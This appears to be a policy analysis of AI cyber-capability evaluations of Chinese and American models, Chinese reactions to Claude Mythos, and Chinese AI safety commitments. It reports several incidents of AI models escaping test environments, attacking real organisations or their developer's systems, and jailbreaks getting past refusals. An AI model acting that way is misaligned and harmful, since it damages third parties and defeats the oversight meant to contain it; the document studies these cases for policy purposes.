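One success in ten suggests a success rate of 10%, but luck matters a great deal in so few attempts. Suppose K3 has the same chance of success, p, on every attempt. The probability that it succeeds at least once in ten is

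1 − (1 − p)^10

and this falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.25%. The probability that it succeeds once or not at all is

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9

and this falls to 2.5% when p is about 45%. By the usual convention, values of p outside those two points are implausible, and everything between them is compatible with the result. At the bottom of that range an attacker would need about 400 attempts on average to succeed once. At the top, two or three would usually be enough.

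The same problem affects the comparison with other models. The most capable closed models had completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If K3 were as good as the model with 6 successes, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still occur about 6% of the time. For the model with 7 successes, it would occur about 2% of the time. The complete runs alone are therefore decent evidence that K3 is less reliable, but they give little indication of how much less.

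ExploitBench gives firmer evidence. K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty, so K3's true rate is probably below 7%. The strongest models succeeded on nearly 50% of the tasks.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run of the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone at a real company might notice the failed attempts, but the practice network had no one watching for them.

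### Two findings and two policy stories

People with opposite aims could each use the assessment to support their position. Lutnick used it to declare American dominance in AI. Shen, writing in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, reported the same low score as a challenge to "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open-source AI. Both accepted the measurement. If K3 is far behind, Lutnick can say that America is winning, and a defender of Chinese models can say that there is little reason to restrict them.

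The safeguards finding supports the opposite conclusion. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. His letter quotes the safeguards finding twice and omits the low scores (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also cited an August incident in which K3 got out of a test environment and reached the open internet. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a US security firm had reported the escape, and similar breaches had involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

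The safeguards finding is weaker evidence than Khanna's use of it suggests. The institutes reported no refusal rate for K3 and had no American rate for comparison because they had turned off the American models' safeguards. UK AISI had already found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. When V4 Pro refused, the testers asked again a few times. A careful reader should have expected something similar from K3 before the test.

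The two findings are easier to reconcile if the capability gap is measured in time. UK AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders can prepare, because abilities that are now behind safeguards in closed models will later be available without them. It estimated that window at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On this view, K3's low score is reassuring only for now, and its missing safeguards matter because similar models will later be more capable.

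### The distillation accusations and China's replies

The test came out during another dispute about Moonshot. Just beforehand, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used advanced chips, some of them in Thailand, according to Just Security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for this kind of distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that the administration had given no evidence.

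Kratsios was also one of the two White House officials whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage CAISI that spring. Nothing suggests that Kratsios influenced the K3 test, but a Chinese official could reasonably connect the accusation with the assessment.

China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, four days after the test. Its spokesperson said the accusations had no factual basis and did not account for how close together Chinese and American models had been released, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry replied again on 9 September, after further American announcements. It called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures,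 but also offered to talk, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Both replies address the accusation, and neither mentions the test. This omission doesn't show that China accepts the results, since the July remarks were a response to a question about distillation and sanctions. The replies also don't prove that China rejects allied test results, because the ministry was rejecting a charge made without published evidence, which was much easier to attack than a set of scores.

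The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because if the public version of an American model refuses most hacking requests, a company that trains on its answers will learn general coding skills but few hacking techniques. But a company that built its model without distillation and put little effort into hacking would get a similar score, so the score cannot show whether K3 was distilled.

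### What an ally's name is worth

Remler argues in Just Security that the United States should turn the K3 exercise into standing joint assessments with close partners, which would make any restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". The argument has some merit because Britain has less to gain than the United States from keeping Chinese models out of the market, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

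How much an ally's signature adds depends on how often the ally would refuse to sign. The hypothetical tester described earlier flags 60% of harmless models, and its report of danger raises a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 27%. If an ally signs every report it receives, the estimate stays at 27%. If the ally blocks half of the false alarms and none of the true ones, the false-alarm rate falls to 30% and a joint report raises the estimate to 43%. If a neutral tester instead repeated the work separately, with errors independent of the first tester's, and also found danger, the estimate would rise to 77%.

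There is fairly good evidence that UK AISI is an ally that would sometimes refuse. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The institute relies on both companies' voluntary cooperation, so these reports were awkward for them as well as for the institute.

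Some evidence also suggests that the two institutes agree when they work separately. CAISI's own test of GLM-5.2 found that the model matched an American one four months older on cyber tasks. UK AISI also estimated a four-month gap using 70 tasks of its own, though its network simulations suggested a gap of nearly seven months. This agreement supports CAISI's credibility more than a joint report does, because readers of the K3 assessment see a single set of numbers and cannot tell whether each institute would have reached them alone. To strengthen that credibility, the two governments would do better to test and publish separately so that readers can compare the results.

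Even so, Beijing may distrust the alliance rather than American companies, in which case adding more allies would not help. Remler suggests bringing in testers from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a Taiwanese signature would probably make a report easier for Beijing to dismiss. The same article calls for action to "degrade China's AI developers", and any Chinese official who reads it will see that it proposes using test results to decide which Chinese models to restrict. Allied testing is more likely to persuade businesses and governments elsewhere, whom Remler also wants to reach.

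The K3 case is a weak test of the argument because the main result was mild. A Chinese official loses little by accepting that a Chinese model is bad at hacking. It would be a harder test if allied testers found a Chinese model dangerous and Washington banned it on that basis.

Testing with an ally has the practical advantage that a joint result is harder to suppress, because the other government has a copy and can publish it. Khanna's letter cites reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, and asks Lutnick to explain. Khanna also complained that the agency had lost one leader in April after four days and another in July after three months.

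Khanna also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing its tests of Chinese propaganda and censorship. The omission probably makes the agency's reports easier for China to accept, though it looks like a gap from Washington. The K3 assessment covers only hacking, which China also regards as dangerous. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

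When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data because it did not want to release weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot acknowledged that the new model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

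In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched an American model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No other open-weight model had reached that level. The reassuring result of the July assessment had held for about three months, until K3.1 Pro launched in October. A Chinese company with a reason to play down the danger and a British institute that Beijing might suspect of exaggerating it had both found that Moonshot's models were getting better at hacking. Their agreement is harder to dismiss than a joint report by two allies.

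## How China received American claims about Claude Mythos

The DeepSeek and Kimi cases involved foreign governments' reports about Chinese models, whereas Chinese readers now had to judge an American company's report that its own model was dangerous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said the model was too good at hacking for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations. This arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to repair important software before similar models spread. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese companies.

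### What Anthropic claimed and published

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic's own figures show a larger improvement in exploiting flaws, which means building working attacks that use them, than in finding them. An older model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack overnight and had one the next morning.

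Outsiders had to take those figures on trust, but they could inspect some of the flaws. One, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg decodes each frame in pieces called slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, where 65,535 means "no slice yet". Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, but an attacker can build a frame with so many that one is numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues admitted it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working attack. Another flaw, 27 years old, let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

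Any programmer in Beijing can confirm that these flaws were real by comparing the old code with the repair, but can't tell from the code whether a model found them without human help or how often it failed first. Anthropic also withheld most of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

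As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing even one comma changes the hash, and there is no known practical way to write a second document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. Readers can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the report in April. Before the release, they cannot tell from the hash whether the report describes a real flaw.

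### What outsiders confirmed and disputed

UK AISI had access to the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, later used to test Kimi K3. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. As in the K3 test, the simulated networks had no active defenders.

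Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version in May, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Glasswing members had been using that stronger version since April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The first British results therefore understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had given those members.

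Many people outside China also doubted the claims. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, reported that Mythos had found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and saw "no evidence" that Mythos did better than earlier tools. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. A commenter on an American newsletter thought Anthropic was "just trying to IPO by peddling fear".

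In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which tested exploitation, and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from the companies. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free usage. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The doubters' case was therefore much stronger on finding flaws than on exploiting them.

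Chinese laboratories could not run any of these tests on Mythos. Anthropic already restricted access from China. The US government then cut off all foreign access to Mythos in June, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Many Chinese programmers use ordinary Claude models despite Anthropic's restrictions, but Mythos is much harder to obtain because Anthropic supplies it only to named organisations. At most, Chinese engineers could study the repaired flaws and see whether their own models found them in the old code. That would test how hard the flaws were to find but reveal little about Mythos.

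### April: belief in the ability, suspicion of the motive

Chinese technology writers mostly believed Anthropic, though they had reason to be hostile. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports controls on exports to China, and some people there call Claude the "anti-China AI". ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a selection of early reactions and describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem", with few people loudly doubting the model's abilities. The newsletter's editors chose the pieces, so they may not be representative.

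Some Chinese commentators suspected Anthropic's motives. A writer for Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei announcing that evil nations would soon have the same ability, that Mythos would protect upright companies, and that they should wire the money now. The writer added that "collecting protection money makes money too." The technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart thought the restricted release showed real caution, but that Anthropic, which might soon sell shares, was also using it to signal its pricing power.

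Neither suspicion is evidence against the model's capability. Demanding protection money works best when the threat is real, and Glasswing's members had access to the model and would soon have noticed if it were ordinary. Founder Park's conclusion was also unwelcome to its readers. Its writer argued that if the best models stop being public, trailing companies will no longer be able to train on their outputs or even learn how they work.

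An anonymous security researcher interviewed by the outlet X.PIN conditionally accepted the claims about Mythos's capability but thought the immediate danger was modest, because the published flaws were not yet the kind that would let attackers empty people's Alipay accounts. The researcher worried more that people with little skill would soon be able to carry out attacks that used to take experts months.

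China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC saw a particular danger to China because its banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members would learn of those flaws first, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. This concern is reasonable even though anyone can install a public fix, because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. Anthropic reported that Mythos could turn known flaws into attacks before most users had installed the fix, and Chinese organisations without early notice could be among the last to install it.

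### From concern to countermeasures

Some Chinese scientists regarded the danger as shared by all countries. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London on 17–19 April, ten days after the announcement. They signed a statement urging countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. The signatories warned that groups with limited skills might gain some state-level attack methods within a year.

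By late April, Chinese security experts were also alarmed, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised in The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026). The headline implies more initial doubt than ChinaTalk had found, perhaps because security experts were harder to convince than technology writers. In May the Chinese security company NSFOCUS began its *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) with an overview of what Mythos could do.

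In June the discussion turned to national power. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, accepted that such models had made a "generational leap" and could penetrate finance, energy and defence systems. But in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li called Glasswing "an exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed technology under its own control.

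Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, went further and compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou complained that American organisations could scan Chinese systems for flaws with a model that China could not see, and called for a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent.

At the same conference, Zhou launched a tool that 360 claimed could find flaws as well as Mythos did, according to NetEase's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026). The company reported 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. It also started a defence alliance modelled on Glasswing. American readers have reason to be as wary of 360's figures as Chinese readers were of Anthropic's motives, since 360 had a product to sell and few of the flaws had been confirmed. But its claim has some outside support. The Wall Street Journal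 reported that month that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in some security settings, according to TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026), and Epoch AI had already found that Mythos's lead was least certain in finding flaws.

Chinese officials' views became public in August through Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, the sources said, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. They were reportedly preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted against Chinese ones first. Such sanctions would have little effect on Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

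The clearest official statement came on 13 September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprinted the opening, in which Chen called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. Chen listed six risks. The first was to political security, and the second was a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattack and defence, for which Chen gave Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. According to the translation in Stan's *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (2026), Chen wrote that the two models marked a point where AI was making finding flaws and developing malware markedly more efficient and easier to weaponise.

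Chen saw a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against it. Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen also did not mention China's own hacking. Chen, the head of an intelligence service, accepted an American company's account of what its model could do and presented the danger as coming from "some countries and organizations".

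### Why Chinese readers believed it

Independent confirmation probably mattered less than one might expect. A writer for GeekPark, Founder Park's parent, was already treating Mythos as dangerous on 8 April, the day after the announcement. None of the reactions ChinaTalk translated mentions the British test, though that test may have influenced officials later.

The flaws that anyone could inspect are a better explanation, at least for specialists. X.PIN's researcher used the published cases to judge both what they showed and how much harm they could do. Familiarity probably helped too, because Chinese programmers already liked Claude's coding tools, and many readers would have thought a strong new model likely before they saw any evidence.

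Founder Park and Cyber Zen Heart took the capability seriously even though they thought restricting the release might be profitable, so an apparent sacrifice of sales can't have persuaded them. Other readers may have seen the lost sales as a costly signal and believed Anthropic for that reason. GeekPark's writer did call the restricted release a high-stakes bet.

A better example of an admission against interest is Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that Claude had broken into the live systems of three real organisations during security tests. Claude reached them through an internet connection left open by accident. It also uploaded a malicious program that 15 real systems downloaded. Huanqiu's *360升级“中国版Mythos”图龙锋，应对AI攻防新风险* (2026), from the Chinese-language site of Global Times, reported the disclosure as fact. The disclosure came too late to explain why people in China believed the claims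 about Mythos in April, and a Chinese state outlet has its own reasons to repeat bad news about an American company.

Several of the later speakers also had an interest in believing the claims. Security companies such as 360 and NSFOCUS sell more when customers fear AI attacks, and the same fear makes a security ministry more important. Li's case for self-reliance is stronger if the American lead is real. These speakers might have accepted an exaggerated claim just as readily, so their agreement is weaker support for Anthropic's evidence than the agreement of the technology writers, some of whom were passing on bad news about China's own AI companies.

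### Why defence came before restraint

China's early response was to develop both defensive and offensive cyber abilities. Security companies and leading universities were doing so by June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Zhou's deterrent would be another model that could find and exploit flaws. At China's National Cybersecurity Week in September, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the internet regulator, called AI-driven attacks a key variable in national cybersecurity, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026). The newspaper presented AI-based defence as the answer.

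A government planning for the worst case would respond this way even if it half doubted Anthropic. Suppose an unprepared China would lose 100 if the claim about Mythos were true, and preparing costs 5 and prevents the loss (all the figures are invented). Preparing is worthwhile if the claim is more than 5% likely to be true. A minister who thinks it 10% likely will order the same repairs as one who thinks it 90% likely, so the repairs are weak evidence of what either believes.

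Chinese officials who believe their government's accusations of American hacking will also expect the worst case, in which American agencies use all of Mythos's capabilities against China. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that in August a foreign ministry spokesperson called the United States a "hacking empire" and accused its National Security Agency of planting the means to disrupt China's national time service.

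Restraint is a harder choice. Suppose that China would lose 30 units of ground to the United States by holding back its own hacking models. If it acted alone, it would avoid only the harm those models might do at home, say 10 units if the claim is true. A minister who was certain of the claim would still refuse to hold them back. Smaller measures, such as Moonshot's precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro, can involve a smaller loss.

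If the United States held back too, China might avoid a loss of 60. Even if holding back still meant a loss of 30, the minister should agree to a mutual limit once the claim seemed more than 50% likely. On these figures, more convincing evidence about Mythos could change whether China accepts a limit that binds both countries, but not its decision to repair its networks or its refusal to hold back alone.

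## The safety commitments of Chinese AI companies

On 24 December 2024, well before Mythos, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, launched by the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad, also signed, but Moonshot did not.

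American officials cannot watch Chinese AI companies test their models, so they have to judge the companies largely by their safety commitments and later publications.

### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. Each company promises to put someone in charge of safety, set up a team to assess risks, and take "appropriate" precautions when it releases open models. It also promises that its red team (testers who act as attackers) will examine each model before every release or update. The other four promises are to protect its data, protect its computing infrastructure, tell the public about each model's abilities, limits and risks, and study the dangers of newer technology such as agents and robots.

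The testing clause gives priority to a model's reasoning and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could satisfy it by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. The transparency clause covers safety measures and general risks but does not mention test results, so a signatory could honour the whole document without publishing any.

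The commitments include no penalties and no provision for an inspector, though they invite oversight from "all stakeholders". CAICT, the ministry's research academy, follows up with the signatories. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that CAICT asked them to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk policies and encouraged the companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk.

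The answers appeared that July on a website listing 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found them fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. The site also listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22. These were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, so they did little to extend the commitments to frontier model developers.

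CnAISDA published an expanded version the same month, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Signatories would now assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and try to prevent it, and a seventh promise covered international cooperation. The new text did not define those scenarios and dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. DeepSeek does not appear to have withdrawn, although AI Frontiers reported that it was missing from the second round. The published text does not list signatories, and Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17.

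According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies in 2026 to register their models for a round of safety tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Individual companies made most of that year's other changes.

### How the Seoul commitments differ

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by early 2025. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Seoul commitments with a Chinese counterpart and concludes that the Chinese document was probably modelled on them, because the wording is very similar and in places identical. The two documents differ most on what a company does when a model turns out to be dangerous.

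| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models before each release or update | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release |
| Outside testers | No mention | Consider outside evaluations where appropriate |
| Thresholds | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable |
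| Danger above the threshold | General steps to reduce risk | Do not develop or deploy the model if nothing brings the risk down |
| Publication | Describe safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Open models | Take "appropriate" precautions | No separate clause |
| Security | Protect data, software and hardware, and plan for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights |

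If a company's safety promise includes a threshold, others can test whether the company kept it. For example, a company might promise not to release any model that completes a certain simulated network attack more than half the time. If a rival runs the attack 100 times on the released model and the model completes it 80 times, the company has either broken its promise or tested the model badly. No test score could show that a company had broken a promise to set "realistic" baselines.

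Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to help the economy and was still feeling the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That may be right, but the stronger Seoul wording had had little effect in China either, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025, eight months after the deadline for publishing frameworks, that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled the commitments.

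### What the companies have published

SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of them. It found a published safety result for 31, only nine of which had one by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review. Seven of the companies, all but Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the December 2024 commitments.

These totals make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. SemiAnalysis counted releases back to 2021, three years before anyone signed, and 857 releases from nine companies must include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would report on separately. The total of nine is harder to excuse, because the signatories promised to test before release, and a result published months later doesn't show that they did.

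DeepSeek, for example, did not publish safety results for R1 until September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, in a *Nature* paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of an older OpenAI model, and acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give workable plans for making explosives. This admission went against DeepSeek's interest, and it fits CAISI's finding that the company's models were easy to jailbreak. But the tests mostly measured bias and refusals, and gave little evidence of what R1 could do for a skilled attacker.

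In August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

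Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports three hacking scores. On ExploitBench, the benchmark that the British and American institutes used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, while its predecessor solved 29. The card also gives the agent program, the sampling settings and the limit on interactions. American testers can download the weights and repeat the work.

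These are real capability results, but they also work as advertising. Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find flaws, and the card presents the model's hacking scores as achievements alongside its coding scores. The card has no results on refusals or biological weapons and does not report what the two-week evaluation found, so readers cannot tell from it how well the model's safeguards work.

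Readers also cannot tell what finding would have stopped the release. Zhipu announced the delay on 14 August and released the weights as planned on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The evaluation may have gone well, or Zhipu may have fixed the date regardless of the results. A published threshold of the kind Zhipu promised at Seoul would help show which was true. The delay also gave only temporary protection, since the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model afterwards. The licence requires companies offering GLM-5.3 as a service to pass a security review only if their annual revenue exceeds $10 billion, so the requirement would apply to few criminals.

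In October, Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This was in some ways a stronger precaution than a delay, because its effect lasts longer and the company published a score for the result. Moonshot had not signed the 2024 commitments, so whether a company has signed them is a poor guide to how careful it will be.

In December 2026 MiniMax disclosed that its new M4 model had broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, escaped from a test environment and attacked the company's own systems, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and reserved them for a few approved research institutions in China. American testers can now examine the public M4 but not the version behind the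 most serious claims, which is the same problem Chinese laboratories had with Mythos.

The same article reports that DeepSeek had just published a policy for managing "systemic risk", with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy is closer to a Seoul-style safety framework than anything in the 2024 commitments, which DeepSeek had signed nearly two years earlier. Outsiders will learn more about the policy when a powerful model fails to meet its requirements.

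### Whether Chinese developers test and publish

Remler, the former State Department official, wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation, "but Chinese developers do neither." The claim about publication was largely right. R1's safety results were an exception, and Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have since made other detailed disclosures, but such disclosures are still not general practice.

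The claim about testing is harder to establish, because a company can test without publishing. Chinese law already requires companies to register their models and do some testing, according to Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), although the early rules mainly concerned the content AI produced and spread online. In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders argued that their companies reduced risks in their own way and shouldn't be judged through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). Cultural context may explain why a Chinese company worries more about political content, but it doesn't explain why the company would withhold results from cyberattack tests.

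The models' behavior is better evidence of whether developers tested them, and that evidence is mixed. DeepSeek released R1-0528 five months after promising to red-team its models, yet a common jailbreak got past the model's refusals almost every time in CAISI's tests. A competent red team would have found that weakness quickly, so DeepSeek either did not look for it or released the model anyway, which its promise allowed. By contrast, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's hijacking tests. Models rarely resist hijacking that well by accident, so Zhipu had probably done security work that it had not fully reported. "Neither" is therefore too strong for Chinese developers as a group, though it may have been fair to some of them.

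Signatures alone should count for little as evidence that companies test rigorously, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30 of every 100 companies test rigorously. Signing is free and pleases a ministry, so 90% of the rigorous companies sign, and so do 80% of the others. Of the 83 signatories, 27 test rigorously. Learning that a company has signed should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it tests rigorously from 30% to only about 33%.

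Publishing test results better distinguishes companies that test rigorously from those that don't, because a company that hasn't run the tests would have to invent the results, and outsiders could catch it by testing the open weights. Suppose 30% of companies test rigorously, and half of those publish detailed results at launch, compared with only 5% of the others. A company that publishes such results then has about an 81% chance of being rigorous. A company that doesn't has about an 18% chance, which justifies suspicion but not certainty.

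A company's silence about its evaluation results is weaker evidence that they are bad when publishing them could hurt the company. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that when sellers can prove their quality with no downside, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who says nothing. The best sellers disclose, the next best then disclose to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, and so on. But a Chinese AI company can be hurt by publishing, since a high hacking score might help Washington justify restrictions and a low refusal rate might bring trouble with regulators at home. Customers who choose models on price and coding ability may not reward the disclosure either. A company with respectable results could therefore reasonably keep them private.

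### What state supervision adds

Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities and sometimes come before regulation. AIIA working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect their commitments to become law have a reason to prepare to comply, even if nobody can yet punish them for failing to.

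Some readers trust the companies' safety commitments less because of the state's involvement. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that freer societies would consider parts of the state's idea of safety unsafe. The ministry that oversees CAICT is also responsible for developing Chinese industry, so a damaging evaluation result would embarrass the ministry as well as the company.

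These two views are compatible because state pressure can make a company both more likely to run a test and less likely to let foreigners see a bad result. If officials care most about political content, strict supervision will produce a lot of testing for it. An American can therefore believe that Chinese companies obey their regulators and still know very little about whether the companies' models help with weapons. Sheehan accepts that Americans cannot take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a danger, but argues that detailed conversation often reveals whether the officials have thought seriously about it.

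### The same doubt about American companies

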